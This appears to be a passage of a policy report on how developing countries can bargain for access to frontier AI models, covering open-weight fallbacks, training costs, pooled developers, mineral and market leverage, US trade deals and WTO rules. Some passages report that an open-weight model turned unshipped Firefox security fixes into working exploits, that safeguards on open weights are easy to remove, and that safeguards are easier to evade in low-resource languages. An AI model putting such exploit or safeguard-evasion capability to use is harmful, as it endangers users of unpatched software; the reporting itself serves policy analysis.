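Two later measurements roughly agree. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) tested the successor model, GLM-5.3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compared those two models on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anyone can now download a model that performs about as well on these tests as Mythos 5, which the US government in June barred foreigners from using.

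The same institute's July tests give a rough idea of cost. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A long attack on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

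However, AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices. A government that buys from a Chinese developer's own service at those prices still depends on a foreign supplier. To be independent, it has to run the model itself. Amazon Ergo, one of the largest, has about 1.1 trillion weights, which fill about 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. That is far more than a single AI chip holds, so a ministry needs a server full of expensive chips to answer even one question. The chips cost the same whether ten people use them or ten thousand, which makes sharing a regional data centre attractive.

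A poorer country can settle for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A district hospital that wants help with letters and translation may find the performance of last year's frontier models good enough.

### Whether open releases will continue

No one has promised to release another open-weight model. If releases stopped now and frontier models kept improving, Kimi's lag behind them would grow from 93 days to 458 by December 2027. Existing copies would work as well as before, but they would be a worse substitute for the models others were using.

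Governments have a strong reason to stop the release of open-weight models, because the safeguards are easy to remove and nobody can recall the copies. Abecassis and colleagues expect that as open models approach the capability of the closed models that already worry security agencies, those agencies will push to prevent their release, as governments once did with nuclear technology and cryptography. China's draft export controls would give Beijing some say over such releases. The most capable models may also fail the safety test that *Beyond the Binary* proposes for open releases.

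People disagree about how dangerous the releases have been so far. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For six Firefox releases, the model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unrepaired browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious website for the attacker to copy files from their computer.

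Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that people have exaggerated the danger. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming in April, yet more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of harm. An attacker who has found a browser flaw still needs other things, for example a way to get people to the malicious website. But after a wave of serious vulnerabilities became public in October, Lambert admitted being nervous about this view and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the costly period ahead.

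In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues instead that it is too late to keep these abilities from attackers. If Washington accepted that, it would have less reason to deny the closed models to foreign defenders. It might also conclude that somebody should stop the next open release.

Companies will probably keep releasing open models for ordinary office work for some time. Chinese companies and at least one large American company now publish strong ones, so no single government can end the supply. It is much less certain that companies will openly release the models most capable at hacking or biology. A cautious government should download the best current models now, check that their licences allow the uses it has in mind (the licence for Meta's Llama prohibits most military applications), and test whether it can run them.

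### Building a model, alone or with others

A government could also try to build its own model. The obstacle is money, at least if it wants one near the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for a leading model and for the cluster of chips that trains it:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
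| A leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A country that paid these sums once would have a frontier model for a few months. To stay at the frontier, it would have to keep paying and obtain the chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else.

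In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. India and the Emirates, however, have far more money or engineers than Malawi. In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) adds that public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, and recommends that they help businesses use existing AI. A small national model for local languages can still be a good investment, but it does little to improve a country's bargaining position in talks about frontier access.

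Pooling resources looks more promising. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice. Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint developer for what they call AI bridge powers, mid-sized economies with some chips, researchers and data of their own. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so each member pays less when more countries join. Every member would have guaranteed access to the model and a say in its training.

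Some of their evidence that such a group could reach the frontier is weaker than it looks. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left long ago for well-paid jobs in California and would have to be persuaded to return. In October 2025, the G7 countries without the United States had compute equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Five planned European sites, each with more than 100,000 chips by 2027, would narrow that gap if US compute did not grow.

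Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the proposal or to the research behind it, acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI compute of the United States, and they expect a substantial gap through 2030. Newer methods let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so members would not have to put all their chips in one place. But nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the scale of the largest models, and none of the methods increases the number of chips available.

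Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Abecassis and colleagues write of tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the Carnegie Endowment fellow puts the cost for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. Part of the difference is presumably the cost of staying at the frontier after reaching it. Most developing countries could not afford even the lower figure without rich partners.

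Those partners might not invite developing countries. The proposal is meant for countries with something substantial to pool. A former principal scientific adviser to India's government helped write it, but most of the 29 people who worked on it are based in Europe or Canada. A country outside the partnership would be one more foreign customer. It would still gain from having a third supplier, especially one with less interest in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. But no such developer exists yet, and a model that might be ready in 2030 would not help a negotiator whose talks fail next spring.

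### What the best model is worth

The Carnegie Endowment's October 2026 paper can help governments think about how these fallbacks might change. Winter-Levy and co-authors build four scenarios from two variables: how fast the frontier advances, and the "frontier premium", or how much better the best systems are than open-source models and other cheap options. In the invented example above, a coalition whose fallback was an open-weight model worth 7 faced a premium of 3.

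Fast progress and a large gap lead to the scenario called Chokepoint World. A few companies learn to protect their methods and to stop rivals from training models on their models' answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap between American and Chinese systems widens, and security agencies push to limit who may use the best systems. Allied governments might get some access through a tiered system, but the public would get much less. The other three scenarios, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap size.

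The paper acknowledges that the two variables are not independent, since heavy spending on compute may both speed up progress and increase the leader's advantage. A three-month lag is a greater handicap when models improve quickly, so the difference in ability could grow even if the lag stays at three or four months.

At the end of 2026 the frontier is advancing fast and the gap in general ability is still small, so this is not yet Chokepoint World. The events of June showed how quickly a government could bring it closer. The Carnegie paper recommends strategies that work in several scenarios, above all finding a point in the AI supply chain where a country has some power over others. A better fallback is also useful in all four scenarios, though it is hardest to maintain in Chokepoint World, where a country would need it most.

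The UN's scientific panel on AI is less concerned about access to frontier models. Its brief of November 2026, published just before an AI safety summit in Barbados, says that frontier models' effect on economy-wide productivity remains uncertain. Countries can meanwhile build narrow systems for particular tasks. According to Xinhua, the panel also found that they can adapt open-weight models at modest cost with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network, adds that applications built for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. It also notes that users can get past models' safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data.

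For farming advice or sorting patients' records, this is persuasive. A model that is three months behind but trained on good Amharic data will probably serve an Ethiopian clinic better than the latest model without it. However, the panel goes too far in suggesting that countries taking this route can sidestep many of AI's risks, because others can still use frontier models to attack a country that doesn't use them itself.

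### Where a few months matter

Delay does the most harm when someone else gains from being ahead, as attackers do in cyber defence. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed systems. A hospital in Kampala without such access has no such time, because its defenders get the new ability on the day the weights are released, as do criminals who want to hold its records to ransom. Fixes that others make to widely used software will help only if the hospital installs them promptly.

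In science, the harm from delayed access depends on whether a laboratory has competitors. A laboratory in São Paulo competing to patent a new battery material could lose the patent by being three months late. One studying a neglected parasite may have no competitors and would lose only three months, though patients would also wait longer. Models can also gain abilities suddenly. If the newest model can solve a problem and the previous one cannot, a laboratory with only the older model gets little help with that problem while the gap lasts, even if the two models score similarly on a general index.

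A coalition should therefore value its fallback separately for each use. Suppose that access is worth 10 and costs 1 to supply. Nine-tenths of the coalition's needs are office work, for which open-weight models give a fallback of 9.5, and one-tenth is cyber defence, for which the fallback is only 4. If the coalition negotiates for everything at once, its average fallback is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.95. The joint gain is then only 0.05, which is split equally, so the coalition ends with 8.975. If it instead leaves the office workers with open-weight models and bargains only for the defenders, it ends with 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 9.2. The supplier also gains more, 0.25 instead of 0.025, because it no longer has to serve a million office workers who have little need for its best model.

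## Counting what developing countries can offer or withhold

Leverage is the coalition's ability to make the supplier better off if it agrees or worse off if it refuses, unlike a good fallback, which protects the coalition itself. Leverage is easy to overestimate. A country may mine most of the world's supply of a metal that frontier developers hardly use, or an embargo might ruin its own miners before it hurt those developers.

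### Four questions to ask of any lever

- How much do frontier developers or their governments depend on it?
- How fast could they replace it?
- What would withholding it cost the country?
- Could enough countries act together?

Nash's formula shows how the answers combine. In the earlier example, a coalition with a fallback of 7 gave the supplier 2 and ended with 8. Suppose it now threatens that, if the talks fail, it will withhold something whose loss would cost the supplier 2 and the coalition 1. The supplier's fallback drops from 0 to −2 and the coalition's from 7 to 6. The product of the gains becomes (4 − p)(p + 1), which is largest when p = 1.5, so the coalition ends with 8.5. If withholding would cost the coalition 3, its fallback is only 4, the best p is 2.5, and it ends with 7.5. It would have done better to keep quiet. For this example the rule is:

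coalition gives = 2 + (coalition's loss − supplier's loss) ÷ 2

A threat helps only if carrying it out would hurt the supplier more than the coalition, and only if the supplier believes the coalition would do it. The supplier's total loss is roughly its monthly loss multiplied by the number of months it needs to find a replacement, and it is smaller if other countries keep selling. The coalition's loss includes any retaliation, which may be the largest part when dealing with the United States.

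Offers avoid the risk of retaliation that comes with withholding, because they make the supplier better off. A government can, for example, speed up a mining permit or a grid connection. Governments can also trade safety commitments or training data, or exploit the rivalry between the United States and China, but most turn first to minerals, factories, electricity, workers and customers.

### Minerals for chips and minerals for batteries

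The table uses the US Geological Survey's estimates of mine output in 2024.

| Mineral | Main use that matters here | Largest producers among developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tin | Solder that joins chips to circuit boards | Indonesia 17%, Myanmar 11%, Peru 10% |
| Tantalum | Capacitors, which steady the current | Democratic Republic of Congo about 40%, Rwanda about 17% |
| Copper | Cables and transformers in data centres | Democratic Republic of Congo 14%, Peru 11% |
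| Gallium | Some power and radio chips | Almost none (China 99%) |
| Cobalt | Mostly batteries | Democratic Republic of Congo 76% |
| Nickel | Mostly stainless steel, then batteries | Indonesia 59% |

Developing countries' largest shares of mineral supply are in the minerals that AI developers need least. Carmakers worry about cobalt and nickel, but frontier AI developers can buy lithium iron phosphate backup batteries, which contain neither.

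Tin and tantalum look more promising, because electronics makers cannot easily do without them and developing countries mine most of both. But a server contains so little tin that its maker would hardly notice if the price tripled, so producers would have to cut off supply entirely. A cutoff aimed at one country is hard to enforce. After China banned antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, American imports from Thailand and Mexico jumped. The tin producers would also have to agree among themselves, and the last serious attempt to manage the tin price, by the International Tin Council, ended when the council ran out of money in 1985. The two big tantalum producers, Congo and Rwanda, are on opposite sides of a war. In 2024 the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda supports, seized one of Congo's largest tantalum mines.

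No developing country has the leverage over a mineral needed for chips that China has over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several of these metals, and within weeks some car factories abroad had to stop work. In November, as part of a truce, the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China had this leverage because it controlled the refining as well as the ore, and nobody else could build enough refineries in time.

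Congo comes closest with cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas in October, allowing 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it had mined in 2024. The price more than doubled. In December 2025 Congo signed a partnership with the United States that favours American investors in its minerals. Congo wanted investment and help against M23, a reasonable priority for a government at war. But a country can grant the same mineral concession only once, and Congo received no access to AI in return for this one.

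### Indonesia's nickel ban

Indonesia has used a mineral as leverage more successfully than any other developing country, though for a different purpose. It banned the export of raw nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in full in January 2020. Because the ore had to be smelted in Indonesia, Chinese companies built smelters there, and by the government's count nickel exports rose from about $3 billion a year to more than $30 billion.

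The European Union, whose steelmakers wanted the ore, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Indonesia argued that the ban prevented a critical shortage and helped to enforce its mining rules. In November 2022, a panel rejected both defences and ruled that the ban broke the general prohibition on export restrictions in the WTO's agreement on goods. Indonesia appealed, but the WTO's appeals court has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. The appeal has therefore not been heard, and the ban is still in place.

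A mineral embargo to gain AI access would probably be illegal but hard to punish through the WTO. However, Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports worked because buyers could get what they wanted by investing in the country. The ban brought in smelting technology that Chinese companies already had and were willing to share. A frontier AI developer is much less willing to share its model weights, and it doesn't need the ore. Foreigners also own most of Indonesia's new nickel industry. The research group C4ADS estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies controlled about three-quarters of the country's nickel refining capacity.

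Washington has since asked for promises that would weaken this tool. In February 2026, Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on exports of all industrial commodities, including critical minerals, to the United States, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Finalizes Trade Deal with Indonesia* (2026). The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Indonesia will also hold foreign-owned processors of nickel, cobalt and other minerals to its mining quotas, which would mainly affect Chinese companies. In Petromindo's *Indonesia rules out raw mineral exports as US seeks smelter curbs*, the minister Airlangga Hartarto says that the export promise covers only processed minerals and that raw ore must stay in the country.

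Malaysia made a similar promise in October 2025. It has an estimated 16.1 million tonnes of rare earth deposits and has banned the export of raw rare earths since January 2024. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists a Malaysian commitment not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals or rare earths to the United States. *Trump strikes deals on trade, critical minerals in Southeast Asia* pointed out that the joint statement did not specify whether this included raw ore. WorldECR's *Malaysia-US rare earths deal sparks parliamentary clash over sovereignty* treats the promise as a waiver of the ban, but a Malaysian minister quoted by the South China Morning Post denied that rare earths had been a concession. The advocacy group Public Citizen calls export limits the most important tool a resource-rich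 country has for attracting processing. Indonesia's experience with nickel supports that, though few countries have such a large share of any resource.

### Assembly lines

After a factory has etched chips onto a silicon wafer, other plants cut the wafer up, package the chips and test them. Malaysia does about 13% of this work worldwide, by its government's estimate, and the Philippines and Vietnam are also major locations for it. Buyers would notice a stoppage quickly. When the pandemic closed Malaysian plants in 2021, carmakers on other continents had to halt production for lack of parts.

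Most leading AI chips, however, are packaged in Taiwan, so a Malaysian stoppage would hurt car and phone makers more than frontier developers. It would hurt Malaysia most of all, since electrical and electronic goods make up about 40% of its exports. Even a month-long stoppage would lead chip companies to build their next plants in another country.

Mexico matters more to AI, because companies such as Foxconn assemble servers there for American data centres. A frontier developer waiting for those servers could not quickly get them elsewhere. But Mexico sends more than four-fifths of its exports to the United States, and no Mexican government would risk that trade for better access to AI models. In the Nash example, the coalition would lose 30 rather than 3 by withholding. Both countries can still use assembly as an offer, for instance by giving land and quick permits to companies that expand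 there, and ask for access as part of what they get in return.

### Sites and electricity

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's total. The United States accounted for 45% of that, China for 25% and Europe for 15%. Frontier developers therefore depend little on developing countries for sites today. They might want more sites there in future, as grids in rich countries run out of spare capacity.

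Cheap power saves data-centre operators little compared with what they invest. A 100-megawatt data centre that runs all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so a host that charges three cents less per kilowatt-hour than its rivals saves the operator about $26 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $4 billion that the data centre and its chips might cost. An operator would gain far more from starting six months earlier, so the best thing a host can offer is a grid connection that works on the promised date. Many poor countries cannot offer this because their existing customers already suffer blackouts.

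Refusing a site is a weak threat, because developers can often build elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, they built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor. A host's position usually improves once the investor has built something it cannot move, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 as the obsolescing bargain. This applies much less to data centres than to mines and dams, because chips are most of the cost of a data centre, and a company can ship them out. The chips will also be out of date in a few years. A host should therefore ask for access before it approves the building.

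### What the Gulf states bought

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had both electricity and money to offer. In March 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, during President Trump's visit, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a plan to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion and later raised the figure to nearly $1 trillion.

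The Commerce Department did not approve chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain until November 2025, after the announcements. It limited each company to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and set conditions on security and reporting. Washington has also rewarded things other than money. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) carries a headline from July that the United States had relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict.

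The Emirati promise alone averages $140 billion a year, about as much as Kenya's economy produces. Few developing countries could find a hundredth of that, and most already borrow to build power stations. They also lack state investment funds that American companies hope to attract, and bases and alliances that matter to the Pentagon. Even the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both high-income countries, did not secure guaranteed access. They received chips under licences that Washington can change, with much of the capacity going to American operators, and their citizens lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else.

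A poorer country can copy a small part of the method by creating some interdependence, as Winter-Levy and co-authors suggest. American companies that run their own services from a data centre in Johor or Mumbai would lobby against an order that cut it off. Their lobbying would help, but it is more likely to protect the data centre than local customers' access.

### Data-labelling work

Training a model to answer politely or recognise a tumour requires people to label examples and rate answers. Workers in Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela have done much of this work, often for low pay. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who screened violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

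Data labelling matters to developers, but the workers are easy to replace. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya with almost no notice. People elsewhere could do the same tasks the next day. Developers have also turned to doctors, lawyers and programmers for harder judgements, and to automatic checks for tasks with a clear right answer. A strike across several countries would require millions of people, most of them freelancers who have never met, to turn down work they need. A law setting minimum pay and notice is worth having for the workers' sake, but it will not persuade anyone to share a frontier model. Workers who speak a language with few speakers online might be an exception, because a developer has to hire them if it wants its model to work in that language at all.

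### Customers, above all in India

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, more than in any other country except the United States. A supplier that lost a market of 1.4 billion people could not replace it, but could do without it if its users paid little.

ChatGPT's cheapest Indian subscription launched at 399 rupees a month, or about $4.50. If all 100 million Indian users paid it, OpenAI would earn $5.4 billion a year. If 5% did, it would earn $270 million, little more than 1% of its annualized revenue of $20 billion at the end of 2025. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of the subscription, while Google and Perplexity gave theirs to customers of the big telephone companies. All three were evidently giving up revenue to win a share of the future market. India's leverage depends on how large they expect that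 market to be, and it is strongest now, before people have settled on one service.

India has used such power before. In June 2020, after a border clash with China, it banned TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users, and 58 other Chinese apps. Users moved to Instagram and YouTube within weeks. The ban did India little harm because good substitutes existed, and open-weight models might now be good substitutes for office work. The reserve bank's dispute with Mastercard is more relevant to a negotiation. In 2018 the bank ordered card companies to store Indian payment data only in India, and in July 2021 it barred Mastercard from signing up new customers for failing to comply. Mastercard then complied, and the bank lifted the ban after eleven months. A company will accept an expensive condition to stay in a market this large if it can meet the condition by itself, but it cannot promise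 on its own that the US government will never interrupt the service.

So far India has mostly used its market to attract investment. In late 2025 Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced plans worth more than $65 billion between them, much of it for data centres and cloud services. India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served customers worldwide from Indian data centres. India would have done well to offer such a long tax holiday in exchange for a supply guarantee.

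Countries with smaller markets would have to bargain together, but each has a reason to leave the group, because a developer can offer a data centre or a year of free subscriptions to any government that makes a separate deal.

### Data rules and government purchases

Data localisation laws require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. They can make a developer host its model locally if it wants to serve banks or hospitals. India can enforce such a rule, as it did against Mastercard. If Nepal imposed one, the developer would more likely leave or stay out of the market.

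The United States has been closing this route through trade deals. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, compares the ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade that the second Trump administration has concluded. Nine are with developing countries (Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Malaysia), and the tenth is with Taiwan. Most of them commit the partner to let business data cross "trusted borders". Bangladesh must also take the views of American companies into account when it revises its data protection law. India has only a framework meant to shape a later agreement, so it may still be able to get something in return for these promises.

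These agreements restrict government procurement less. Several of their important clauses do not apply to what the state buys for itself, and neither does the new e-commerce agreement among some WTO members. A ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the seller agrees to give notice before withdrawing it, host the data locally or help with the move to another supplier. The ministry loses little by refusing if a rival model is nearly as good. But its leverage is limited because the purchases are small. The earlier bill for a million public employees came to $80 million a year with the best model, about 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025. A seller might change its standard contract for a sale of that size, but it would not oppose its own government.

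### How source-code clauses limit technology transfer

All ten agreements prohibit a developing country from making AI companies share technology in order to sell there, as China did with many foreign companies. Argentina, for example, may not require an American company to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. It also may not make the company use or prefer a particular technology, which seems to rule out a law requiring American firms to build their services on a local model.

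The clause does not mention weights, but they are plainly proprietary knowledge. A law that only companies which deposit their weights with the ministry may sell in Argentina would break it. Some routes remain open:

- **Voluntary deals.** The clause forbids compulsion. The Bangladeshi and Malaysian texts state explicitly that companies may agree to share source code in a commercial contract.
- **Procurement.** Most of the agreements exempt it, so a government could make access to weights a condition of winning a public contract. Jordan's has no explicit exemption.
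- **Investigations.** A regulator or court may demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific inspection or case, if it protects the material from disclosure.

The last exception may not cover model weights. The prohibition applies to any technology, but the exception applies only to source code and algorithms expressed in source code, and weights are a list of numbers and arguably neither. If so, a developer could refuse to let a regulator examine its model directly, though it would have to hand over the program that runs it. Malaysia kept more room to regulate, including a right to require access to software used in critical infrastructure. Countries still negotiating should ask for the exception to name model weights and safety testing.

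American policy on digital trade has changed before. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for rules on source code, data flows and localisation in the WTO talks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government that makes a permanent commitment to please one administration may find that the next would not have asked for it.

### Digital taxes and American tariffs

A digital services tax applies to the local revenue of large digital companies, usually from advertising, online marketplaces or users' data. Governments introduced these taxes because companies with many customers but no office in a country often pay little tax there. Most were not designed for AI subscriptions, so a government would have to write a new one to tax frontier developers.

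A country can use a digital services tax as leverage by offering to give it up. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (2026) expects the taxes to be part of any compromise between Washington and the countries that impose them. So far, Washington has had the advantage. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after Trump threatened to end trade talks. India had abolished its levy on online advertising two months earlier, before any deal. Giardini (2025) found that governments were withdrawing digital taxes and adopting fewer limits on data flows even without a formal commitment to the United States.

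They had reason to be careful, because Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the Trade Representative impose tariffs in response to foreign policies that burden American commerce. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) reports a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods from 22 July 2026, with many exemptions. The grounds included digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol and deforestation. A separate tariff over forced labour brings the total to 37.5% for some Brazilian goods. The Trade Representative has indicated that digital services taxes could be next.

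Suppose a country collects 3% on $500 million of digital revenue, or $15 million a year, and sells $10 billion of goods to the United States. A 10% tariff on those goods would come to as much as $1 billion. American importers pay the duty, but they would make the exporters absorb some of it and would buy less. The country would lose far more than the companies, so the threat would fail the Nash test.

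All ten reciprocal agreements now forbid digital taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) notes that the texts do not specify whether discrimination is judged by a tax's purpose or its effect. A broad consumption tax should be allowed if it falls equally on local and foreign services, and it raises money, but that equal treatment means it gives no leverage.

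The countries that signed received little certainty in return for their promises. Most of the agreements let the United States add tariffs for reasons such as national security, and DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal* cites analysts who found far more obligations on Indonesia than on the United States. In the forced-labour tariffs of July 2026, listed by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Indonesia and Malaysia face a 10% rate, the same as India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, which have not concluded such agreements. Nigeria and South Africa face 12.5%. Further tariffs may widen the difference, but so far Washington appears to have given little in return for the promises. The agreements take effect only after both sides have completed their legal procedures and exchanged notices, so a government that has not yet sent its notice can still try to get something for it.

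Some of the agreements also make it harder for countries to act together. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before they enter a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". If Bangladesh or Jordan signs such an agreement, the United States may terminate its own agreement with that country, though it must first try consultations with Bangladesh. An access coalition would have to consider whether its treaty might count as such a digital trade agreement.

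### The lapsed ban on duties for electronic transmissions

In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They renewed this moratorium every few years until their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. There, the United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Türkiye would accept only a two-year extension. The moratorium expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

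USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames the two holdouts for blocking a text that 164 members supported. Delegates from Africa, Asia and South America told the Third World Network that the American negotiating strategy was largely responsible. Both accounts can be true, since either side could have secured a renewal by accepting the other's date. Türkiye announced in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the General Council, which runs the WTO between conferences, took no decision in October (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). At the end of November, substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next conference is not due until 2028.

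In theory, then, Brazil could charge a duty each time a Brazilian company gets an answer from a model in Virginia. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) explains why no country has done so. Members never agreed whether the moratorium covered only the signal or also the film, software or service it carried. A customs office would have to decide what the product is, what it is worth, where it comes from and when it crosses the border. Indonesia is the only member known to have created a tariff heading for digital goods. It set the rate at zero and has promised Washington that it will abolish the heading. A 10% duty on $100 million of imported AI services would also raise $10 million mostly from the importing country's own companies.

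The useful part of this leverage is the power to withhold consent. American companies want a permanent, worldwide promise not to charge these duties, and under the WTO's consensus rule a single member can block it. By insisting on two years, Brazil preserved that power for the next conference. The power is losing value, however, because the United States is obtaining the promise elsewhere. All ten reciprocal agreements include it, and 23 WTO members have exempted one another from the duties since 8 May. Another 67 members, including China, Malaysia, Peru and the Philippines, have adopted an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans the duties and will take effect once 45 have formally accepted it, under the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). Opponents have kept that agreement out of the WTO's rulebook, and the United States, which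 is not one of the 67, disputes the director-general's right even to act as its depositary, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports.

### Ranking the levers

Levers rank higher here if a government can use them at home at modest cost. The ranking is a judgement about bargaining for model access, and a country that wanted smelters would put nickel first. None of these levers seems strong enough on its own to make Washington guarantee supply.

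| Rank | Lever | Main holders | Supplier's dependence | Time to replace | Cost of withholding | Joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users and future revenue | India; then Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | Moderate now, perhaps high later | No replacement for India | Moderate if substitutes are good | Hard: developers can reward defectors |
| 2 | Government purchases | All, especially India, Brazil and Indonesia | Low for one buyer | Months | Low | Promising |
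| 3 | Digital trade promises not yet given | India, Brazil, South Africa | Moderate: Washington wants them | Washington is collecting them elsewhere | Risk of tariffs | Weakening with each deal |
| 4 | Sites and power, as an offer | Malaysia, India, Brazil | Low but growing | Months to years | Lost investment | Poor: hosts compete |
| 5 | Local data rules | India; others only together | Low to moderate | Companies may comply or leave | Fewer services, risk of tariffs | Limited by US agreements |
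| 6 | Server and chip assembly | Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam, Philippines | High for servers, moderate for chips | Months to years | Ruinous | Very poor |
| 7 | Tin and tantalum | Indonesia, Myanmar, Peru, DR Congo, Rwanda | High for tiny amounts | Weeks through third countries | High for miners | Poor |
| 8 | Cobalt and nickel | DR Congo, Indonesia | Low for AI, higher for other industries | Years, or a different battery | High | Unnecessary for cobalt |
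| 9 | Digital services taxes | Countries that have not promised to avoid them | Low | Not applicable | Very high if the US retaliates | Poor so far |
| 10 | Duties on transmissions | Brazil, India, South Africa | Low | Not applicable | Falls on local users | Poor |
| 11 | Data labelling | Kenya, Philippines, India, Venezuela | Moderate | Days | High for workers | Very poor |

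## Trading restraint for access: the nuclear bargain

A country without scarce minerals or a large market can still bargain by promising not to do something dangerous. Nearly every state has made such a promise about nuclear weapons, and in return the countries that had nuclear technology agreed to share its peaceful uses. Several proposals for AI copy this exchange, so its results are relevant to negotiators.

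### What states promised in 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and five members qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article II, all other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

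In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Members must also facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge, with due regard for the needs of developing areas. In Article VI, they also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More than half a century later, the world still has about 12,000 nuclear warheads.

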